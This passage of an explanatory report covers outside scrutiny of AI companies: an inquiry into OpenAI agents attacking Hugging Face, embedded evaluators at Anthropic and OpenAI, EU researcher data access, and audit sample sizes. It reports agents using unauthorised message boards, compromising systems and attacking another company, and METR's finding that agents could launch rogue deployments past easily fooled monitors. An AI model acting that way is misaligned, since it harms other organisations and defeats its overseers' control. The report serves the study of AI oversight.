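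OpenAI also chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The company had said in a public talk that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not examine either activity. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies.

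About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released. After the attack, the company deactivated and encrypted the model, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, since the model had just attacked another company, but it meant that the investigators could describe the agents' stated reasons without being able to test them by rerunning the model with, say, an achievable task or a clearer prohibition to see whether it still joined in.

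The remaining 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that the investigators also used to read the evidence. They had little choice but to use some form of AI, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). But GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious. The investigators noticed no outright lies, but they were not confident that they would have caught any. A model from another developer would have been a more obvious choice, but using one could have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor.

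### Redactions and the next invitation

Before the work began, OpenAI agreed that the investigators could describe the inquiry's general scope and terms, but it could redact any other information that was not already public. The confidential version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty of them in the published version and cited intellectual property as its reason for withholding the rest. The investigators paraphrased some of the withheld passages and marked the paraphrases. They were also allowed to mark most other gaps, such as a missing explanation of how the research model had been trained, and to state that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

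OpenAI also commented on drafts, and Wijk and colleagues made changes to structure, emphasis and tone in response. In a footnote, they wrote that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected "judgment calls" about drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive claims.

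The evaluators admit that they hope to be invited back, which few auditors would do, and the admission makes their report more credible in one way and less in another. The numbers can probably be trusted, since a false one would be hard to defend later, but readers cannot tell which findings would have come first or sounded harsher if the evaluators had not wanted another invitation.

Critics went further, objecting that three people were too few, that the questions were too narrow, and that an inquiry is not independent if the company under investigation can edit the report and decide whether the investigators return. Some wanted compulsory investigations like those the US National Transportation Safety Board conducts into plane crashes. Others pointed out that OpenAI had twice given the team more time and data, and argued that a company intent on hiding the facts would hardly have helped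 show that its first set of transcripts covered only a third of the activity. Both extensions, however, only filled gaps within the scope OpenAI had set.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR had tried a broader approach before the attack, assessing companies instead of individual models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents working inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR divided this question into means, motive and opportunity. It drew on its own tests of models that the companies shared, information they supplied, public documents, and an exercise in which a METR researcher worked inside a company and looked for weaknesses in its defences.

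METR concluded that agents at all four companies it studied could start a minimal rogue deployment, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). David Rein, the researcher placed inside Anthropic, found that agents there had broad permissions, that some computing jobs ran outside the monitoring system, and that the automated monitors were easy to fool. He also found that the models could not yet do meaningful damage because they were very bad at some essential steps.

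Customers with access to a finished product could not have found any of those weaknesses, which depend on what a company lets its agents do internally, often with unreleased models. The EU's AI Act may not cover such models at all, so for now a voluntary assessment may be the only way for an outsider to learn about them. METR also designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, independently of product releases, which removes the pressure of a launch date.

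### The September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the arrangement and compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

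OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also publicly supported embedded evaluation. Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is much easier to keep, because a company could satisfy it by hiring one firm to run one test, while employee-like access implies a continuing presence and a wide view of the company.

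In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) immediately objected to the comparison with banks and answered "No", arguing that METR had too few staff and was too close to the people it would be checking. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also pointed out that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority whenever it liked. A bank cannot do this to its supervisors, because their power comes from law.

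On 18 September more than 100 people, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, set out what they considered the least that a credible arrangement would need. Their open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent. AI companies do not own or govern them or give them other significant business, and no payment depends on what they find.
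- Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them make their disagreements public.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions are subject to a time limit and protect only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
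- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Some of the signatories have an interest in the outcome, including a member of METR's staff and the chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that has since gone to work inside OpenAI. Everyone signed in a personal capacity. Still, the last condition is useful because it defines the vague phrase "employee-like" by comparing evaluators with the people who do the same job inside the company. Employees' access varies, and that of an engineer who maintains the billing system would be of little help in deciding whether a model deceives its developers.

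The letter also refers to AEF-1, an existing standard that sets terms for this kind of work. It lists METR's May report as an early use of the standard, along with work by Transluce and by SecureBio, another evaluator. A shared standard could save readers from having to work out from each report's small print how much freedom the evaluators had. But AEF-1 is voluntary, and the letter calls for such conditions to be enforced.

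### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic was the first to publish an arrangement. In *An update on independent evaluators*, posted on 15 October 2026, it said that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

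METR's six-member team works at Anthropic with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), says Anthropic said the team could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team. That access comes close to meeting the letter's test. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto publication.

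The veto was a change from the older terms on which METR had, shortly before, reviewed a section of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or blocked it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they made only minor changes after its comments.

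The first results under the new terms came out on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

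Anthropic left the report by Jurkovic and colleagues alone when it had the power to suppress it, but cut heavily from the embedded team's report when it no longer had that power. The most likely explanation is that the embedded team had seen extensive data of value to a competitor, while Jurkovic and colleagues had seen one document, much of which Anthropic was going to publish anyway. If so, embedded evaluation involves an awkward trade-off, because the more an evaluator sees, the less of the evidence readers are likely to get.

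Even so, METR used its new position to disagree with Anthropic. On the same day, it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own threshold for an early warning. Gyges wrote before any of this work appeared. The review weakens the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to contradict it, but not the objection that Anthropic could end the arrangement.

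### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, a month after Anthropic, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four organisations take part, each with its own subject, so it meets the letter's demand for several evaluators better than a single team would.

Apollo Research has the broadest task. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them under control. The team will examine whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened while OpenAI was using models internally, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it. For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected models and checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in its training), along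 with relevant training data, test results, monitoring records and conversations with researchers.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), let METR set its own priorities within the access agreed for that run. METR can therefore examine at least part of what the Hugging Face inquiry had to leave out, namely how bad behaviour develops during training. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

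Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's staff find and fix problems in training, and will publish some of what they learn. This looks like a step towards the white-box access to closed models that Charnock and colleagues found missing in January. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work more than an assessment. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Even so, the chance that OpenAI might still buy its assessor is hard to reconcile with the letter's first condition. OpenAI's protocols do provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

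Transluce's stay is the shortest, and its published terms are the most detailed. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, checking how well the company's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they will have access to a handful of models and their raw written reasoning, including at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also review selected tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. OpenAI approves each staff member in advance, pays for computing but not for Transluce's work, and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

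| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | Number unspecified; OpenAI approves each person |
| Duration | "Ongoing", under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Systems | Nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
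| What the company can redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about limits | Whether redactions occurred and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affect its conclusions, and which questions it could not assess | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

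### What redaction rights cover

All three agreements let the company redact far more than the letter would, which accepts redactions only for critical interests. Almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, so a right to redact non-public information covers almost all the evidence. Apollo has obtained a useful limit, since OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But a company that wants to hide something embarrassing can often find a genuine secret in the same paragraph, and readers cannot tell which of the two was the reason for the redaction.

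The right to describe limits partly makes up for this. Apollo Research calls it "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. If METR reports that a conclusion rests on evidence it cannot show, readers can give that conclusion less weight, or trust METR and accept it. Without this right, they would not know that evidence was missing. Readers still cannot check the conclusion, however, so those who distrust METR gain little from knowing that it found the hidden evidence persuasive.

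Data protection law settles such disputes better, at least for automated decisions about individuals, because under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling an authority or a court decides what the other side may see. The AI companies make that decision themselves. Transluce can appeal, first to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's complete report. That committee comes closest to a neutral judge in these agreements, but it belongs to the foundation behind the company.

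Transluce's agreement goes beyond ordinary redaction by barring it from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was such a model. If the same clause had applied in July, the investigators could have published their results on GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents, and little about the rest.

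### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

Transluce, one of OpenAI's own assessors, wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same criticism in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find its conditions unacceptable.

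OpenAI defends the pilot as a beginning. A spokesperson told the broadcaster that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also presents the programme as fulfilling the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but notes that the company did not mention Altman's stronger promise. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details.

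The accord asked only for a partnership with outside evaluators, and OpenAI has four. The agreements do not yet deliver the employee-like access that Altman pledged. The letter defines this as letting an assessor see what a senior member of OpenAI's risk staff sees, which is presumably more than a handful of models for six weeks. The claim that standards do not exist is also hard to accept, because AEF-1 was already in use in May and the letter had appeared two months before the programme. The agreements are still better than what OpenAI offered in July, when the evaluators had only records of a single incident.

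How much the shortfall matters depends on what the evaluator is trying to establish. Transluce can judge the quality of a test for deception from the test itself, its results and a few models. Apollo, however, has to establish that no model has tried to undermine its controls during internal use, and any system it cannot examine might have done so. By 4 December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had limited the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), and researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

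### Talking to employees

OpenAI keeps a list of employees whom Apollo's team may talk to freely. If anyone else approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

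There are decent reasons for such rules. Employees can be wrong, they may pass on a colleague's secrets, and a company might fairly object to office gossip appearing in a safety report. The confirmation procedure also forces the company to take a position on a specific claim, which can be informative. But the rules make it hard for employees to raise concerns privately, and outsiders often need that help. Von Arx observed that employees tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. In Australia, the Ombudsman's staff did not learn how officials had handled the legal advice on Robodebt until a royal commission compelled people to answer questions.

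Employees also have to believe that talking is safe. The letter's conditions would protect evaluators from retaliation and entitle them to candid conversations with employees, but they include no protection for the employees themselves. An evaluator can't provide that protection by contract, since the company decides whom to employ. An engineer whom Britain's data protection regulator orders to attend an interview is in a stronger position than one who volunteers, because the law requires an answer.

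## Access for independent researchers

Independent researchers are far more numerous than the few embedded evaluators whom companies choose to admit, and they choose their own questions. The hiring study by three finance scholars, for example, did not require OpenAI to agree that bias against names was worth measuring. But academics, journalists and nonprofits have no legal or contractual right to evidence from an AI company. They work with what is public or for sale, and a company can withdraw either.

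Social media companies have already done this. Twitter ended academics' free access to its research interface in 2023, and a year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for studying its platforms (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, is the only statutory scheme in force that gives researchers a right to company data. Legislators wrote it with social media in mind, but it now also covers one AI chatbot.

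### Who qualifies and what they can ask for

Article 40 covers only online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large", meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. There are 28 of them, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*.

Researchers at universities and nonprofit groups can ask one of these companies directly for public data, such as posts and comments. For data that only the company can see, a national regulator must first vet the researcher. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, lists seven conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and show that they can keep the data secure. They must request no more data than the project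 needs and commit to making the results available free of charge. The project must also help people understand a systemic risk in the EU or judge a company's measures against one. Systemic risks include harm to fundamental rights, so a study of discrimination can qualify.

The non-public data can be revealing. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* cites personalised recommendation histories and internal documentation as examples. The preamble to the delegated act, the detailed rules the Commission adopted in July 2025, adds the results of experiments in which a company shows different versions of a feature to different users. An outsider could hardly reproduce those experiments.

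One of the first requests concerned AI. In *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, AlgorithmWatch describes its concern that the AI-written summaries in Google's search results are taking readers away from news sites. It asked Google how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read the summary. Google presumably knows, but black-box testing could not reveal this because it depends on what millions of people do.

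### Who decides, and how a company can object

The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides on applications. For most of these companies, that country is Ireland. Researchers can apply there directly or through the regulator in their own country, which makes a first assessment and forwards the application. Applicants do not have to live in the EU, but they must apply separately for each platform, as Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, a record of a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS.

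If the regulator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" on the researcher's behalf. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, which Article 40 allows only if the company says that it does not have the data or that handing them over would seriously endanger the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose other data that would serve the same purpose or another way of giving access, such as letting researchers analyse the records on a secure server instead of sending them a copy. The regulator has another 15 days to decide. Mediation can follow, and a company that thinks the researcher is entitled to nothing may have to go to court, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide to the Irish procedure by the law firm Matheson.

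In principle, this is better than the embedded evaluators' arrangement, because a regulator rules on confidentiality before the research starts and the researcher has a duty to publish.

### The first year

The scheme opened at the end of October 2025. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, some of them about AI features (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In mid-September, Weller told her audience that regulators still had not approved any applications.

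One published account conflicts with this. On 4 September, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to investigate Google. AlgorithmWatch's own pages describe only a request for access, so Vermeulen and Lemoine may have assumed it had been granted.

In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), a research team describes its failed request for TikTok data. The team applied through the Dutch regulator on the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator replied on 19 February, after about 80 working days, the period the delegated act allows. The application failed on five of seven counts. Among other things, the researchers had not said enough about their independence from commercial interests or proved that they could keep the data secure and confidential. Two of them had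 taken part in an official pilot that discussed how Article 40 should work. If researchers with that experience fail on documentation, a sociologist applying for the first time will probably struggle too. Better paperwork can fix such faults, but each new attempt may take another four months.

So far the delay has come from the regulators' vetting, not from companies' objections. Matheson wrote in 2026 that the Irish regulator had yet to send its first reasoned request. Until it does, nobody can know how it will treat a claim that data are a trade secret, which is likely to be the main dispute with AI companies.

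While the rules were being written, the companies objected that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers would handle them carelessly. Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell such data to paying customers. That is a fair answer for advertising data, but less so for private messages or chatbot conversations, which can include medical details. For those, the better answer is that applicants are vetted, and any who cannot protect the data are refused access.

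### The fine on X

The Commission has enforced the simpler right to public data. On 5 December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, in its first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). One of the three violations was X's failure to give researchers the required access. The others were the blue checkmark that X sells, which the Commission considered deceptive, and an inadequate archive of advertisements.

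According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, researchers could no longer access X's data independently, and X's application procedure was full of obstacles. The Commission gave X 90 working days to fix this. It had opened the investigation two years earlier, according to PBS's *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025). A doctoral student whom X turned away in 2023 might well have finished a thesis on another topic by then. The fine may still help later applicants, because other companies now know that a slow and complicated form can count as a refusal.

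### What Article 40 does not reach

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first generative AI service designated under the Act. A researcher could then request, for example, records showing which sources ChatGPT cites on an election, or whether its search shows men and women different job vacancies.

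It is less clear whether this extends to ordinary conversations. The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and many conversations never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, which would extend vetted researchers' access to it. OpenAI could dispute this. The right to public data may also be of little use here, since most of what a chatbot writes is visible to only one person.

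Other AI developers have no such duty unless they also run a designated service, as Google does. A recruitment tool is unlikely ever to have 45 million monthly users. The scheme would also not cover the hiring study by Gao and colleagues, because they tested models through the interfaces that companies sell to programmers.

Article 40 also doesn't clearly give researchers access to a model itself. It gives them "data", a word that neither the Act nor the delegated act defines. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this gap by reading the word narrowly, to mean predefined sets of anonymised figures. An applicant might claim that a model's activations are data too, but a regulator that has rejected applications over security paperwork seems unlikely to agree. The same article lets regulators and the Commission make a company explain how its algorithms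 work and how it tests them, but it gives researchers neither that power nor a right to run their own experiments. They can hope only for a form of outside-the-box access, to existing records about a system.

### A research interface

Researchers who want to study the model itself have only proposals for access, which no law requires companies to adopt. Bucknall and Trager (2023) proposed the first, an interface built for research, in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*. They classified the kinds of access a company can give, checked which kinds earlier research had used most, and interviewed AI researchers about what they needed. They found that lack of access often limited research and that needs varied greatly between fields.

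That variation is the main argument for offering different levels of access. The hiring study needed only the models' answers, whereas the work on race directions needed activations. Researchers would need to fine-tune a model to test whether a little further training brings back a prejudice that the developer had suppressed. At every level, the company would have to keep old versions of the model running, because nobody can check a published result on a model that has since changed.

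Companies have mostly made existing access cheaper for researchers rather than letting them examine more of the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have run programmes that give selected researchers free credits for their ordinary interfaces, and some companies have let outsiders apply to test a model before its release. Credits help university departments with small budgets, but they provide no more access than a paying customer has. Researchers who need to examine a model's internals therefore tend to use models with downloadable weights, as Karvonen and Marks did, and cannot be sure that their findings hold for the closed models that most people use.

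Bucknall and Trager accept that companies have a good reason to restrict access: to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Detailed outputs can also help a competitor copy a model. Bucknall and Trager propose giving each researcher the minimum access that the project requires. Few projects need the riskiest kind of access, so the company could reserve it for a small number of vetted people.

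If a company vets the researchers who apply for access, it can turn away its critics. Researchers at Stanford suggested in 2022 that an independent review board should handle requests for deeper access to models. The record of Article 40 suggests that even a body independent of the companies can go a year without approving anyone.

### A safe harbour for testing

Even ordinary access can be risky for a researcher who uses it to find faults. To learn whether a model will help someone make a weapon, a tester has to ask it for that help, which companies' terms of use generally forbid. An automated filter cannot easily distinguish the tester from a criminal. In the winter of 2023–24 the image generator Midjourney banned Reid Southen, a film artist who had been showing that it could reproduce scenes from well-known films.

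*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two promises that companies could make to people who test their models in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. Such testing includes red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue these testers. Many software firms already promise this to people who report security holes. The technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend testers' accounts, or to give testers an independent way to get them back. Universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for testers in advance, so that companies would not choose who evaluates their models.

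Neither promise expands what a researcher can examine. Longpre and colleagues still regard the technical promise as a precondition for wider research, because earlier or deeper access helps little if a researcher may lose their account halfway through a study. They welcome companies' credits and invitations to testers, but consider a safe harbour more independent of companies' control.

Protection under the proposal depends on what people do, so criminals could not keep it just by posing as researchers. Someone who publishes working instructions for an attack, or uses them on a real victim, would break the rules and lose protection. The company could also keep blocking dangerous answers, since it would be promising only not to punish people for asking. Speed is a harder problem, because a company that sees an account extracting instructions for a nerve agent has to act within minutes and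 may find out only afterwards that the account belonged to a university. Vetting researchers in advance would prevent most such mistakes but would again exclude people without an institution behind them, such as Southen.

A company can change the terms of a voluntary promise, as Twitter did with its free interface. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, therefore asked governments in 2023 to clarify and extend legal protection for independent testers. A follow-up paper by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a way to send each report to every developer whose model may share the flaw. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's, so a tester who reports it to only one company leaves the others exposed.

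### Whether embedded evaluators are enough

A company that has given inside access to METR or Apollo Research could argue that it no longer needs to open its models to hundreds of academics. This is reasonable for some questions, because researchers can't use a public interface to study how a model's behaviour developed during training or what an unreleased model did inside the company. A few people on the premises are also easier to supervise than several hundred accounts.

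Embedding makes broad access more necessary for most other questions. None of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to find out whether its models treat job applicants fairly. A researcher with a lasting right of access would also have less reason than Wijk and colleagues had to worry about being invited back.

Independent researchers could also check some of the embedded evaluators' conclusions when a company has redacted the evidence. They could test conclusions about publicly available models, provided that they have a detailed enough interface and the company does not close their accounts.

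## How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

Companies and auditors argue mostly about how far into a model an auditor may look, but a lack of data or computing power can also limit an audit. An auditor who can read every weight of a hiring model but has only 50 test applications may learn less about discrimination than a customer who can submit 5,000. A November 2026 study by Goyal and colleagues varied access, data and computing power together to find which matters most for three kinds of audit.

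### How the experiment worked

The researchers used small neural networks, called probes, as automated auditors. Each probe receives whatever an auditor could get from a model, such as its answers or activations, and estimates what the audit is meant to find. They trained each probe on examples where they already knew the truth, then scored it on new ones.

At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer. The next level added the raw score or log-probabilities behind the answer. Later levels added the activations of hidden layers, which lie between input and output, starting near the output and working back. The team measured data by the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power by the number of adjustable parameters in the probe. They ran every combination of access, data and computing power 64 times with different random choices. If two combinations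 gave the same accuracy, an auditor could swap one for the other. For instance, a company that refuses to reveal a hidden layer might offer several thousand more queries instead.

| | Fairness gap | Faked answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
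| Probe parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Measure | Mean absolute error | AUROC | AUROC |

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the estimates and the true values. If a model selects 50% of men and 42% of women, the gap is 0.08, and a probe that estimates it at 0.05 is off by 0.03. AUROC measures how well a probe separates two kinds of case, such as faked and honest answers. It is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen faked answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A probe that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

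### Estimating a fairness gap

For the first task, the researchers trained small classifiers on artificial data. Each classifier took five numbers about a person, including one that marked which of two groups the person belonged to, and output yes or no. During training, the researchers penalised some classifiers for treating the groups differently and rewarded others for it, so the size of the difference in treatment varied widely between classifiers.

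Deeper access cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A fairness gap is the difference between two averages of a model's answers, so the answers already contain the information the auditor needs, and the main difficulty is collecting enough of them.

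The result for computing power is less reliable. With 100 queries to process, the smallest probes had layers one neuron wide, so some of the benefit of a larger probe came from removing a severe limitation. An auditor with thousands of answers would not need a neural network and could subtract one group's selection rate from the other's. The result for data is more likely to hold for large commercial models, because the uncertainty in an average depends on the number of answers, not the size of the model that gave them.

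### How many decisions a discrimination test needs

Suppose an equality body sends invented applications from men and women to a screening tool that selects about half of all applicants, and sees only the tool's decisions. The two groups' results will differ a little by chance. The body therefore wants a test that reports a gap only 5% of the time when none exists (5% significance) and finds a real gap of a given size 80% of the time (80% power). The number of decisions it needs for each group is approximately

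n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where p is the average selection rate, d is the gap, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for 5% significance and 80% power. Finding a 5-point gap takes about 1,570 decisions per group, or 3,140 in all. A 10-point gap takes about 390 per group and a 1-point gap about 39,000, because halving the gap quadruples the work. Selection rates near 50% are the hardest case. If the tool selected only about 10% of applicants, a 5-point gap would take about 565 decisions per group.

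Matched pairs like those in the hiring study by Gao and colleagues can reduce the number of tests needed even further, because both profiles in a pair have the same qualifications. If a tool gave different answers in 10% of pairs, about 310 pairs would be enough to detect a 5-point gap. But such pairs show only whether the name itself affects the result. A tool that deducts points for career breaks would treat both profiles alike, so an investigator looking for indirect discrimination also needs data on real applicants.

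An audit that uses real applicants needs many applications when the group being studied is small. If one applicant in twenty is a woman from an ethnic minority, an investigator needs about 16,500 applications to find a 5-point gap between these women and everyone else.

Limits on the number of questions can obstruct a discrimination test more than limits on access. At 500 questions a day, testing for a 5-point gap takes about a week, and testing for a 1-point gap takes more than five months. An equality body that asks for technical testing under Article 77 of the AI Act should therefore specify how many decisions it needs to test as well as the level of access. Deeper access becomes useful once the body has found a gap, because it can help explain or repair the gap, as Karvonen and Marks did with their race directions.

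### The Apple Card inquiry

New York's financial regulator ran a large investigation of this kind using records of real decisions. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on Apple's new card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar difference between his limit and his wife's. Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the lending decisions, raised both women's limits within days.

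The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes the evidence the department used. Staff reviewed several thousand pages of records and written answers, met with Apple and the card's issuer, Goldman Sachs, and interviewed witnesses and applicants who had complained. They also analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch in August 2019 until the first complaints. They used regression, a statistical method that can compare outcomes for men and women while holding other characteristics constant.

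The department found no unlawful discrimination, and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. Spouses who complained typically had different credit scores from their partners, and in some couples only one person was named on the mortgage. The bank could also explain every complainant's result by factors such as income, debts and missed payments.

By the formula above, 400,000 applicants split evenly between two groups are enough to detect a gap in approval rates of less than half a percentage point. The bank's model alone could not have provided evidence about approval rates, because those also depend on who applies. The department did consider the model, but the report describes a check of the bank's safeguards against using prohibited characteristics and does not describe experiments on the model.

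The regression may still have missed the effect of past discrimination. If such discrimination has lowered some women's credit scores, comparing men and women with the same score leaves that effect out. The department acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate inequality. Its report does not list the characteristics it held constant or give the estimates, so outsiders cannot judge how much this matters.

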